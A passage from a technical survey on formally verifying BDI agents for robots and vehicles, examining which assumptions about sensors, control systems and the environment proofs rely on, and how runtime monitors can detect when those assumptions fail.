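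The scheme strictly limits what a specification may refer to. Zave summarises the paper as showing that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". A belief is inside the machine, so a strict specification would begin with the percept, and the agent's reasoning cycle would supply the step from percept to belief. The requirement in the table is also weak because "eventually" sets no deadline. A useful version would need times and distances in every row.

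Fisher, Dennis and Webster make the same kind of argument about their search robot. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes that it has found a human or that the area is empty. They assume that its sensors detect humans accurately and that its motors work, and conclude that the robot will find the human or the area really is empty. This answers Smith's complaint about internal actions as long as somebody supplies the assumptions and has evidence for them.

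### Which assumptions researchers state

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines how often researchers supply them for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machinery. It separates an abstract guarantee, which is true of a model, from an operational guarantee, which is true of a real system in its surroundings. An assumption connects the two, as in Zave and Jackson's formula. If the model has the property and the assumption holds, the real system has the property too.

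The survey covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and the monitoring of running systems. Li and colleagues extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and labelled each assumption with one or more subjects. Of the 637 labels, 53.8 per cent concern the model, for example its mathematical form or the range over which it is accurate. Only 8.5 per cent concern sensing and perception. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting performance. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted without stating it. They cite a paper by Yang and Ozay as an exception, because its safety guarantee explicitly assumes a limit on how many measurements can go missing in a given period.

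These figures are approximate. Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions by hand, and they warn that their broadest label may include some assumptions about sensing. Their search probably favoured papers on modelling and verification, and some authors may have left out assumptions to save space. The survey is also not specifically about BDI agents.

Even so, it supports Dennis and colleagues' concern about hidden assumptions. Proofs about physical systems can include their assumptions about sensors, but apparently many do not. A belief-relative proof makes the omission easier to find, because every B in front of a fact about the world marks a place that needs a statement about sensing. People can still leave that statement out, as Webster and colleagues did when they went from an aircraft's belief about its direction to the claim that it turns.

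Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state limits on sensor noise, delay and missing data, along with a minimum detection rate for the objects that matter most to safety. They also want researchers to show how a guarantee changes as sensing gets worse. For the obstacle robot, this would mean replacing □(obstacle → ◇B obstacle) with figures for how often and at what distance the system misses an obstacle, and how late the percept can arrive.

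## What must the sensors get right before the proof applies to the world?

Dennis and colleagues supply the missing statements about the world for their search-and-rescue robot.

### From visiting every square to finding the human

The argument starts from the AJPF result that a robot which never believes it sees a human eventually believes it has been at every square:

□¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ ... ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

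(The article also prints this with □ in front of the whole implication. That would require the robot to keep going back to squares it has already checked, which the program never does. The version above matches the article's explanation and the input to its theorem prover.)

Dennis and colleagues then add three assumptions. In these, `at(robot, X, Y)` and `at(human, X, Y)` refer to real positions, and ↔ means "if and only if".

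| Assumption | Statement |
|---|---|
| Correct sensors | □(B human ↔ the robot and the human are in the same square) |
| Correct movement | for every square, □(B at(X, Y) ↔ at(robot, X, Y)) |
| Stationary human | for one of the squares, □at(human, X, Y) |

The goal is to prove that the robot eventually finds the human, meaning that the two are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human.

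Suppose the human is at (1, 2). If the robot believes at some moment that it sees a human, then by correct sensors the two are in the same square at that moment, and the robot has found the human. If it never believes this, we get a contradiction:

1. By the AJPF result, the robot eventually believes it is at (1, 2).
2. By correct movement, it really is at (1, 2) at that moment.
3. The human never leaves (1, 2), so the two are in the same square.
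4. By correct sensors, the robot believes it sees a human, although we supposed that it never does.

So the robot must find the human. Dennis and colleagues wrote all this with 28 yes-or-no propositions, and an online theorem prover called the Logics Workbench proved it automatically.

The proof uses both directions of the sensor assumption. The case where the robot reports a human requires that the sensors make no false sightings, and step 4 requires that they miss no one. The proof uses only one direction of the movement assumption, which is that if the robot believes it is in a square, it really is there. The proof would still work if the robot passed through squares without knowing it.

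### How the proof breaks

Suppose the sensors miss someone in square (1, 2). The robot enters, receives no percept, records the square as empty and moves on. After the last square it believes the whole area is empty, and it leaves. Fisher, Dennis and Webster discuss a similar case, in which the sensors miss a survivor under rubble. They say this does not make the system incorrect, because it made the best decisions it could with the information it had.

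If the sensors can instead report someone who is not there, the searching robot may mistake a coat for a person in the first square, stop searching, and message the robot that lifts rubble. The lifting robot's program adds the content of a message to its beliefs without checking it, so both robots now have the same false belief. Dennis and colleagues also prove that once the searching robot believes it has found a human, the lifting robot eventually believes the human is free. They assume that messages always arrive, but they don't need to assume that messages are true, because the conclusion is only about a belief.

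The movement assumption fails if the wheels jam. The plan also records the new position before it orders the move, so no sensor supplies the belief `at(1, 2)`, and part of "correct movement" is an assumption that the program's own prediction comes true. Read literally, the movement assumption is false even for a robot that works perfectly, because the robot believes it is in the new square while it is still moving there.

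A weaker assumption is enough to repair the proof:

□(B at(X, Y) → ◇at(robot, X, Y))

If the robot believes it is in a square, it eventually gets there, and a stationary human will still be there when it arrives. This is a claim about the motors and navigation, so evidence for it must come from the control system. The programmer could instead make the robot wait for a position sensor to confirm each move, but AJPF could not then prove that the robot comes to believe it has visited every square.

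Finally, suppose the human can walk. The robot checks (0, 0), correctly records it as empty, and leaves. The human then moves from (1, 2) to (0, 0). The robot checks the other eight squares and concludes that the area is empty, even though its sensors and wheels worked perfectly. Dennis and colleagues point out that the proof requires the human to stay still, and that they had to state this assumption explicitly.

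### Which errors are dangerous?

Many safety properties need less from the sensors than the rescue robot does. Dennis and colleagues also wrote an agent for a car's adaptive cruise control, and proved that whenever it accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. We can add an assumption that the belief is true whenever the agent has it:

| Statement | Source |
|---|---|
| □(A accelerate → B safe) | AJPF |
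| □(B safe → safe) | assumption about sensing |
| □(A accelerate → safe) | follows from the other two |

For the property to hold in the world, the agent must believe the distance is safe only when it is. A false "safe" could let the car accelerate into danger. If the distance is safe but the agent does not believe it, the car does not accelerate, and the property still holds. It would hold even if the sensors never reported "safe", although the car would then be useless.

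What an agent does without information determines which sensor errors are dangerous. The obstacle robot follows its path unless it believes there is an obstacle, so if its sensor stops working, it keeps going. A robot that moves only when it believes the way is clear would stop. Designers can make a broken sensor harmless by requiring positive evidence before the agent acts, but only if the abstraction engine sends "clear" when the sensor data show that the way is clear. If it sends "clear" whenever it has not detected an obstacle, a broken sensor is as dangerous as before.

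Letting sensors err toward missing a belief also works only if doing nothing is safe. In the cruise control program, the car brakes when it loses the belief `safe`, unless the driver is already braking. A missed "safe" can therefore cause a collision, rather than just a delay, if another car is close behind. The theorem about accelerating would still be true, because it does not cover braking.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) give a more detailed way to decide which errors matter. They point out that missing a vehicle, or detecting one that does not exist, may be hazardous close to the car but harmless far away. Their method starts from a dangerous manoeuvre, such as turning left across the path of an oncoming car, and works back to the sequences of perception errors that would cause it. Missing the oncoming car in one video frame may make no difference, but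 missing it in several consecutive frames could lead the system to believe the road is clear. The perception system must then keep such sequences rare, which is more realistic than requiring it to get every frame right.

Proofs of liveness properties usually also require the agent to recognise a condition when it holds. To prove that the cruise control car eventually reaches the speed limit, we would have to assume that the agent comes to believe "safe" often enough when it is true. Fisher, Dennis and Webster likewise leave it to an analysis of their satellite's sensors to show that the satellite detects when it has left its path.

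This second requirement can be hard to spot. For a satellite that has to take up the middle position in a formation, Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent eventually believes it is in position. To conclude that the satellite really gets there, they add only the assumption that this belief is true. The added assumption rules out a false belief that the satellite has arrived. The AJPF result already assumes that whenever the satellite carries out its plan, it eventually believes it has arrived, and this would be false if the sensors failed to register the arrival.

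### Beliefs that have gone out of date

A belief that was true when the sensor took its measurement can be false by the time the agent acts on it. For the cruise control proof, "safe" has to be true when the agent acts. Before then, software has to turn the measurement into a percept, and the agent has to read the percept and choose a plan. Li and colleagues list outdated detections among the perception errors that can contribute to unsafe behaviour.

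*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes a system that makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, and gives 30 metres per second as a common motorway speed. At that speed the car travels three metres between decisions. If its information is half a second old, the car has moved 15 metres since the measurement.

AJPF cannot check whether a percept is still true when the agent uses it, because AJPF has no clock and percepts normally change only after the agent has acted. Model checking did help Dennis and colleagues handle fast-changing information. It led them to add plans for cases such as when their satellite aborts a manoeuvre and then learns that a thruster has broken, or when a thruster it has just repaired breaks again. These plans deal with the order in which percepts arrive, but they do not make the percepts more recent.

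Engineers can allow for some delay when they define a percept. The cruise control agent receives `safe` only if the gap to the car in front is large enough for its own car to stop, even if it takes the maximum assumed time to react. If that maximum also covers the delay in sensing, a slightly old `safe` still justifies accelerating.

The rescue robot has no such allowance. It adds `empty(0, 0)` to its beliefs, and none of its search plans removes it. When the human walks into that square, the belief becomes false and stays false. A belief that comes from a percept disappears when the robot stops perceiving it, but a belief that the program adds remains until a plan deletes it.

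### Facts with no percept

The agent may also have no belief about something that matters. AJPF tries every combination of the percepts on the engineer's list, but it cannot try a percept the engineer left out. If the obstacle robot has no percept for a hole in the floor, no run in the proof contains a hole.

A percept's definition can also leave out something important. The cruise control agent's `safe` depends on the positions, speeds and braking abilities of two cars. If a pedestrian steps between them, `safe` may still be true by that definition, so the agent's belief would be correct even though accelerating would be dangerous. Before anyone relies on □(B safe → safe), they need to show both that the sensors measure distances and speeds correctly and that the definition covers the dangers they care about.

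A learned detector can have the same gap even if nobody chose it. *PCICF* (2025) describes an example from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. A detection system ignores someone on a skateboard because they are moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data. The sensor may have a clear view of the person, but the agent never receives the percept "pedestrian".

Sensors may miss a danger entirely because it is hidden, such as a child behind a parked car or traffic behind a building at a junction. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* explains that if a car assumed every hidden place contained a vehicle travelling at the worst possible speed, it could never join a main road from behind a building, because a sufficiently fast car might always be coming. The paper therefore allows the car to assume that hidden road users keep to reasonable speeds, with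 limits that depend on the road and on who has priority.

This replaces a missing belief with an assumption about how other people behave. To use it, a BDI agent would need a percept such as `view_blocked`. Without that percept, its belief store could be the same on an empty road as beside a van with a child behind it.

### Why "correct sensors" is hard to write for a camera

Dennis and colleagues could write their sensor assumption in one line because, on a grid, the human is either in the robot's square or not. One could write an equally short assumption for a car, such as □(pedestrian ahead → B pedestrian), but a programmer could not work out from it what the software should do with an image. An image is a large array of numbers, and nobody can write down the conditions on those numbers that separate every picture with a pedestrian from every picture without one.

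ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, assumes that engineers can specify a component fully and then check it against the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests, following earlier work, that there may be no such specification for recognising a pedestrian. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the same view. If the only full description of the task is a set of training examples, nobody can fully verify the component, and testing will in general be incomplete.

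Engineers can still write partial specifications. If pedestrians are always under nine feet tall, the software can reject any detection taller than that. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) also suggests rules about changes that should make no difference, such as adding snow to a picture. A detector that finds a pedestrian in the original picture should still find that pedestrian after the snow is added. These rules can expose errors, but a detector could satisfy all of them and still miss people.

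Another option is to specify the result the software must produce, but not how it processes the pixels. Salay and colleagues quote a requirement from earlier work that a system should locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres of their position. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes what a fuller specification would contain. It would list the poses and activities the system must recognise and the lighting, clothing, crowding and degrees of obstruction it must handle. It would also set a detection range for each driving situation, with limits on uncertainty and delay. Engineers can test requirements like these if they know where the pedestrians in their test data were.

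In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a detector's error by comparing its output with a "ground truth" function that gives the right answer for every input. Finding the right answers usually means asking people to label images, and people sometimes disagree. If two people label the same image differently, no detector can agree with both, so some error remains. Better data collection can reduce this error, but training cannot.

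Bensalem and colleagues also doubt that a perfect learned model exists for any real-world task, because failures are so easy to find. If they are right, □(pedestrian ahead → B pedestrian) is false, not just unsupported by evidence, for every camera system that relies on a learned model.

Narrowing the assumption helps somewhat. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) examines TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that helps an aircraft stay on the centreline while taxiing. TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, so an assumption about its accuracy has to specify the lighting. But *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) notes that such an assumption can become false when a system already in use moves to a new environment.

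Even under fixed conditions, a sensor's accuracy can vary within a single discrete state. In the rescue example, the sensor works equally well anywhere in a square, but a camera's performance changes continuously with distance, so a detector may do well at one end of a ten-metre band and badly at the other. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) say in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that engineers know how to build discrete models that cover everything a controller and a moving vehicle can do, but that doing the same for a camera with learned perception is an open problem. Their method estimates how detection varies within each discrete state and assigns the state a range of detection probabilities. They tried it on a simulated car with emergency braking, and they prove that the resulting model is cautious enough with high probability. This is useful evidence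 about a camera, but it cannot replace the assumption of "correct sensors" in the rescue robot's proof, which requires the sensors to be right every time.

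## What must the control system get right?

Even with perfect sensors, the obstacle robot stops only if its brakes respond to the agent's command. The argument for that robot assumed □(A stop → ◇stationary), for which AJPF provides no evidence. To reach a conclusion about the world, engineers must combine the agent proof with a result about the layers that carry out the agent's commands. Researchers have tried this with satellites, cars and rovers. Much of the difficulty is making sure the separate results refer to the same things.

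### A satellite with a broken thruster

Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that moves a satellite in low Earth orbit into position in a formation. Such a satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to deal with some problems by itself. The agent uses one control component to calculate a route and another to follow it. The satellite has thrusters on three axes, each with two fuel lines. If the pressure drops in one line, the agent receives the percept that the thruster is broken and can switch to the other line.

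The proof leaves out both control components, and percepts again arrive at random. On some runs the agent therefore asks for a route and never gets one, and no program could reach its position on those runs. Dennis and colleagues exclude them with explicit assumptions (the names here are simplified):

| Assumption | Statement |
|---|---|
| Planning succeeds | □(A request_route → ◇B have_route) |
| Execution succeeds | □(A follow_route → ◇B in_position) |
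| Switching fuel lines succeeds | □(A switch_line → ◇¬B broken) |
| Every break is repairable | □(B broken → □¬B aborted) |

AJPF then checks that on every run where the assumptions hold, the agent eventually believes it is maintaining its position. A run on which the route never arrives violates those assumptions, so it cannot be a counterexample.

Without thruster failures, the search covered 33 states and took 10 seconds. With three thrusters that could fail, Dennis and colleagues proved the weaker result that, if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is maintaining its position or that it has a broken thruster. This search covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour, 18 minutes and 42 seconds. To prove that the satellite copes with a failure, they had to add the two assumptions about repairs, and could then include failures of the x thruster only. That search covered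 2,890 states and took a little over 7 minutes. When they added the same assumptions for y and z, the formula became too large for AJPF to process in a reasonable time. Explicit assumptions are easier to inspect, but each one makes the search bigger.

These times are out of date, since they come from a dual-core laptop with an operating system released in 2011. The lifter-and-medic example in the 2024 manual takes far less time, but it is a different program, so we cannot tell how much of the speedup comes from the software. Engineers can now also export AJPF's state space to faster model checkers.

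The satellite code worked before anyone tried to verify it. It had been tested in simulation, where a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures at chosen moments, and in a facility where people physically moved model satellites off course. AJPF still found sequences of thruster faults for which the agent had no plan. It generates every sequence that its environment allows, whereas a tester using the gremlin program has to think of a sequence before trying it.

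As we saw, "Execution succeeds" depends on the sensors as well as on control, because it ends in a belief. We can separate the two claims:

- □(A follow_route → ◇in_position) is a claim about the thrusters and the controller.
- □(in_position → ◇B in_position) is a claim about the sensors and the abstraction engine.

A control engineer can provide evidence for the first claim. The assumption about fuel lines combines the same kinds of claim. If the pressure sensor wrongly returned to a normal reading, the agent would stop believing the thruster was broken, and the assumption would hold even though the thruster was dead. The assumption about repairable breaks also restricts the agent's record of whether it has aborted, although it presumably stands for the physical fact that the spare fuel line works.

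Dennis and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee that execution always succeeds, and suggest combining the proof with probabilities. They did support one kind of assumption with another proof. In a formation of four satellites, a lead agent assigns the positions. The proof about the leader assumes that every satellite eventually reports that it is in place. A separate proof shows that, if planning and execution succeed, a follower comes to believe it has sent this report. This supports the leader's assumption as long as messages arrive uncorrupted. AJPF took 18 minutes to check the leader and under 4 to check the follower, and never had to search all the programs together.

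### A safe distance between cars

For adaptive cruise control, Dennis and colleagues could build on an existing proof about motion. In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011) had used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that cars never collide if they obey a simple rule.

Their basic model has two cars on a straight lane. The car in front may brake or accelerate as it likes, within physical limits. The car behind chooses a new acceleration at least once every ε seconds, where ε is the longest reaction time. It may always brake, with a deceleration of at least b. It may choose a gentler deceleration, a steady speed or an acceleration of up to A only if the gap is large enough:

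gap > v²/2b − w²/2B + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. All cars can brake at b or harder, and none can brake harder than B. The first two terms cover the worst combination, in which the car behind has the weakest brakes and the car in front the strongest. The last term covers the reaction time, because the car behind may accelerate for ε seconds before it responds to the other car's braking, and then needs more distance to stop because it is going faster.

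Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, braking lies between 5 and 8 m/s², acceleration is at most 2 m/s², and the reaction time is half a second:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind brakes from 30 m/s | 30² / (2 × 5) | 90 |
| Car in front brakes from 30 m/s | 30² / (2 × 8) | −56.25 |
| Travel during the reaction time | 30 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5² / 2 | 15.25 |
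| Extra braking distance | (2 / 5) × 15.25 | 6.1 |
| Required gap | | 55.1 |

A reaction time of one second would raise the required gap to about 77 metres. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, studied a trade-off for cars that receive updates by radio. If a car waits longer before giving up on an update, the update is more likely to arrive, but the car has to limit its acceleration more.

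The theorem proved in KeYmaera is that a car that starts a safe distance behind another stays a safe distance behind it on every run of the model. Loos and colleagues then extended this to any number of cars and lanes, with cars that join, leave and change lanes. The two-car result is the only fact about the cruise controller that the larger proofs use, so engineers can substitute another controller if they prove it safe for two cars.

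An agent can fit into this scheme because the model does not fix how a car chooses among the permitted accelerations. The theorem covers any program that stays within the rule, including one with its own goals. Dennis and colleagues' agent tries to reach the speed limit and gives way to the driver's pedals. A second version also keeps to the left lane except when overtaking, as the UK Highway Code requires. AJPF showed that the agent still never accelerates without the belief `safe`, or changes lane without believing that the change is safe. Dennis and colleagues explicitly assume that the system calculates `safe` correctly.

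Their preprint shows how much depends on that assumption, because its distance formula omits εv, the product of reaction time and speed. This may be only a misprint, but with the numbers above, the shorter formula gives a gap of 34 metres. At that distance, if the car in front braked as hard as possible, the car behind could hit it at about 14 metres per second. The agent proof would be valid with either formula, because AJPF only tries the percept `safe` as present and absent, and never calculates a distance.

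The control system can also have the right formula but a wrong measurement. Suppose the sensor reads 60 metres when the true gap is 50. Since 60 is more than 55.1, the agent receives `safe` and accelerates. At that moment the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 56.25 metres. The car behind has 106.25 metres to stop in but needs 111.35, so it hits the stationary car at about 7 metres per second. The collision refutes neither theorem. The agent believed it was safe when it accelerated, as the agent theorem requires, and the KeYmaera theorem assumes accurate updates. Loos and colleagues leave sensor inaccuracy to future work. If engineers could show that the sensor never overstates the gap by more than 10 metres, they could require a reading of 65.1 metres and keep the guarantee.

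The two theorems also differ in what they require when the gap is too small. The KeYmaera model requires the car behind to brake, but the AJPF property, □(A accelerate → B safe), only forbids it to accelerate. A car that kept a steady speed towards a slower car would therefore satisfy the property and break the model's rule. The agent has a plan to brake, but it starts only when the agent loses the belief `safe`. Suppose the car starts 40 metres behind the other, with the numbers above. This satisfies the starting condition of the KeYmaera theorem, which leaves out the reaction time and needs only 33.75 metres. The model requires the car to brake, but the agent never had the belief `safe`, so it cannot lose it, and the plan does not start.

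Dennis reports a later proof that comes closer to what the collision proof needs. It shows that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. This still only establishes what the car believes, with no deadline, whereas the collision proof needs real braking of at least 5 m/s² within half a second.

The collision proof applies only if the control system meets three requirements. The brakes must always deliver at least b, which may be hard on ice. The engine must never exceed A. Sensing, transmission, the agent's reasoning and the response of the brakes must together take no longer than ε. The model also makes the simplifying assumption that a chosen acceleration takes effect instantly. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same prover to cars controlled by a neural network.

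### Joining a platoon

AJPF's lack of a clock matters even more when several vehicles have to coordinate. In a platoon, vehicles closely follow a human-driven lead vehicle while automatic controllers handle their speed and steering. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends the leader a request. The leader signals a vehicle in the platoon to open a gap of about 17 metres, waits for confirmation, and then sends its agreement. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand, and the automatic controllers take over as the vehicle closes up.

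In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues wrote the agents for this procedure in Gwendolen. Checking a single agent in AJPF took around 12 hours, so they could not check a whole platoon that way. For the platoon they used a second model checker, UPPAAL, which works on timed automata (state machines with clocks).

| | AJPF | UPPAAL |
|---|---|---|
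| Agent | the program that drives the vehicle | a simplified automaton without beliefs |
| Vehicle and messages | arbitrary inputs, no timing | timed automata |
| Example of a result | a vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed never starts to change lane | if the leader's agreement has arrived, the gap is open |

In the UPPAAL model, changing lane takes 15 to 25 seconds and adjusting the spacing takes 5 to 15 seconds. With a leader and three other vehicles, UPPAAL finished in under 3 seconds. It showed that a completed join takes 50 to 90 seconds.

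The AJPF result in the table rules out a vehicle that changes lane before receiving the agreement, although the property it checks would allow a single run on which the agreement came afterwards. For any such run, AJPF also explores one on which the agreement never comes. The two runs are identical until the lane change, so the vehicle would change lane on both, and AJPF would report the second as a counterexample.

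Kamali and colleagues prove that the combined system has both the agent properties and the timing properties. AJPF's environment allows everything the real vehicle and messages can do, and more, so a property that holds on every run there also holds with the real timing. The agent program contains no timing of its own and its reasoning is fast, so replacing it with a simple automaton does not change the platoon's timing.

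This works only because no requirement nests a belief inside a deadline or a deadline inside a belief. The theorem can combine "the agent believes it has agreement" with "the manoeuvre ends within 90 seconds", but it cannot cover "within 5 seconds, the agent believes there is an obstacle", the kind of statement a collision proof needs.

The two results in the table alone also do not imply Dennis's conclusion that a vehicle never starts to join unless the gap is open. The AJPF result is about a vehicle that *believes* the leader has agreed, while the UPPAAL result is about a vehicle that *has received* the agreement. To connect them, we must assume that the vehicle has this belief only if the leader sent the message. A forged or corrupted message would make that assumption false without affecting either proof.

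Similarly, the automata may not match the program, because Kamali and colleagues built them by hand in UPPAAL. To check the match, they expressed the automata's untimed behaviour as temporal formulas and verified those formulas on the agent program. This is good evidence, though they would prefer to generate the automata automatically.

The physical gap is an assumption too. Kamali and colleagues leave the vehicle controllers to control engineers, and their UPPAAL model assumes that vehicles always adjust their spacing in time. "The gap is open" refers to a flag in the model, so if a real vehicle reported 17 metres after opening only 10, both proofs would still hold. A driver would particularly want the platoon to handle late messages well, but the verified agent code lacks the procedures for them because AJPF could not verify any property once they were added.

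*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later added reasoning about the stretch of road each vehicle needs to operate safely. This brings the proof closer to the vehicles' real positions, but the agent part still uses AJPF and has the same limits.

### Contracts between the modules of a rover

The platoon theorem joins two particular tools, but a robot may have many modules, some of which no model checker can handle. Researchers have therefore looked for a more general way to combine results. They give each module a contract, with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. If each module's guarantee implies the next module's assumption along a chain of modules, the last module's guarantee follows from the first module's assumption.

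Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, apply this to an inspection rover with three modules:

| Module | Guarantee | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | reports an obstacle where one really exists | testing |
| Planner | produces routes without obstacles | proof in Event-B, a formal modelling method |
| Agent | chooses the shortest of those routes | model checking of a Gwendolen program |

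The chain leads from valid camera input to the choice of the shortest obstacle-free route. Unlike most properties in AJPF, the detection contract refers to real obstacles, so the conclusion does too, but only tests support that contract. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that confidence in a module grows when several methods have checked it, since formal methods usually work on an abstraction while tests can run the real code. By that measure, detection is the weakest of the three modules, and the other two depend on it. To conclude that the rover follows the chosen route would require a further contract for the wheels and steering.

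Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover with a longer chain of components: a vision system, a heat sensor, a route planner, a battery monitor and two agents. One agent selects the target and guarantees that it is the charging position exactly when the rover needs to recharge, and otherwise the place with the strongest heat signal. The other agent selects and carries out routes. Researchers proved from the contracts that if every available route is too long for the remaining charge, then eventually the current route leads to the charger, or there is no route to it.

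The agent proof covers only part of its contract. The contract applies to any set of positions, but AJPF checked the target-selecting agent only for specific positions written into the test environment. AJPF's property language cannot express "for all positions", so someone has to argue separately that other positions would make no difference.

The rule for combining the contracts makes another assumption about the world. Under this rule, when a module receives an input and its assumption holds, it eventually produces an output that satisfies its guarantee, and any fact that does not involve the variables it updates is still true at that point. Taken literally, this means the battery does not drain while the planner is working, since the planner does not update the battery level. The error may be tiny for a fast planner, but the theorem compares route lengths with the remaining charge, and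 a rover with just enough power to reach the charger could have too little by the time the planner finishes.

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022, revised August 2026) develops the method for robots that use ROS, a common software framework. Its main example is a simulated rover that visits 12 points in a nuclear waste store and returns to the entrance if it finds high radiation. The paper gives rules for chains, branches, modules with several inputs, and loops. The rule for several inputs assumes that each output stays available until the others arrive.

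Luckcuck and colleagues still apply these rules by hand. They also accept that the link between a contract and the evidence for a module is often informal, because a test report or a model in another language does not translate directly into the logic of the contracts. The tester then uses the contract as a guide, and someone has to judge whether the tests are good enough.

Luckcuck and colleagues treat the control layer mostly as a trusted component. Their method allows engineers to leave out modules that come from libraries a large community has already used and tested, or to merge them into larger units. In the nuclear example, one unit called "Navigation" represents the standard path planner and the controller that sets the wheels' speed. The module that locates the rover is also a standard package, and it is required only to output its estimate of the rover's position. Many robots have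 used these packages, which is a reasonable ground for trust, but that evidence comes from their use elsewhere.

Luckcuck and colleagues also provide a tool that turns contracts into runtime monitors. The monitors currently check each module's guarantees but not its assumptions about its surroundings, so a violation may come from a fault in the module or from an environment its designers did not expect.

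## Can the system detect that an assumption has failed while it runs?

A runtime monitor can check the assumptions behind a proof as well as the guarantees of a module. It runs alongside the system and reports any event that breaks a rule. It checks only the current run, using the percepts the system actually receives, while model checking covers every run of a program in a simulated environment.

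In an unstructured environment, percepts can arrive in any combination, so a monitor has nothing to check. Monitoring is useful when engineers have used a structured environment, which excludes some combinations to make the search smaller. If an excluded combination occurs in operation, the proof no longer covers what the agent does.

### One description for the proof and the monitor

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) generate the AJPF environment and the monitor from the same trace expression, a formal description of the sequences of events that may occur. An event is the arrival or withdrawal of a percept, or an action by the agent.

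Their example is the cruise control agent, with the percepts `safe`, `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. One assumption is that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. If we leave out repeated events that change nothing, the trace expression amounts to this:

```
Unsafe   = +safe : Safe
Safe     = (+driver_accelerates : Pressing) ∨ (-safe : Unsafe)
Pressing = -driver_accelerates : Safe
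```

The colon means "followed by" and ∨ means "or". The monitor stores the current state and looks for a step that matches each new event. If it finds one, it moves to the next state. Otherwise, it reports a violation. In `Unsafe`, for example, `driver_accelerates` matches no step, so the monitor reports a violation. An engineer can join several expressions with ∧, which requires the events to satisfy all of them, and can add a filter so that each expression ignores irrelevant events.

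For model checking, the same assumptions restrict which combinations of percepts can be drawn at random. Four percepts give 16 combinations, of which 10 remain under this assumption and a second one, that the driver never presses both pedals at once.

The trace expression is stricter than the English sentence. In `Pressing`, it does not allow the percept `safe` to disappear until the driver stops accelerating. If the car in front brakes while the driver's foot is on the accelerator, the monitor reports a violation, however quickly the driver reacts.

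The monitor and the environment also have to match. As printed in 2018, the rule for generating the environment keeps only combinations with exactly one event from each mutually exclusive pair. Read literally, this leaves out a driver who touches neither pedal, although the monitor accepts such a driver. The 2018 rule may be a mistake, since a later paper gives a different one, but both papers leave the proof that the monitor and environment match to future work.

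### The cruise control experiment

The proof that Dennis reports, that the car always eventually believes it is safe or braking, comes from this work. Ferrando and colleagues checked the property in three environments:

| Environment | States | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured, written by hand | 4,906 | 32:17 |
| Unstructured, generated from a trace expression | 4,906 | 30:37 |
| Structured, with the two assumptions | 1,677 | 8:22 |

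The original program has the property in every environment, so the assumptions only save time. The team then weakened the program so that the agent no longer overrides a driver who accelerates in unsafe conditions. This version fails in the unstructured environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking, but it passes in the structured environment, where no such driver exists.

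In a motorway simulation, the weakened car could crash if it accelerated in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged the violation when the car accelerated, but logging alone could not prevent a crash.

After a violation, the original program's proof in the unstructured environment still applies, but no proof covers the weakened program. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a violation is not necessarily dangerous, and they leave telling harmless violations from serious ones to future work.

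Trace expressions are hard to read, so *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) adds a language closer to English. In it, engineers can write that one belief occurs only *when* another holds, that one event comes *before* another, or that an action *causes* a belief.

A repeat of the cruise control experiment used a different second assumption, that `driver_accelerates` must arrive before `at_speed_limit`. This reduced the search from 7,378 states to 2,947. The reason given is that a car has to accelerate to reach the speed limit. But the agent can accelerate without the driver. The proof leaves out every run in which the car reaches the limit that way, and the monitor would report a violation on the first such drive. Monitoring is therefore useful during testing, when engineers can still correct an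 assumption and run AJPF again.

On a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, AJPF ran out of memory without the assumptions, but with nine of them it finished in 51 seconds, after exploring 10,438 states. Four of the nine assume that commands to the rover's mast and arm always work. When the team made the mast fail to open, the monitor reported a violation. The monitor took less than a millisecond per event on average, and this did not increase as the run got longer.

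### Missing percepts and false beliefs

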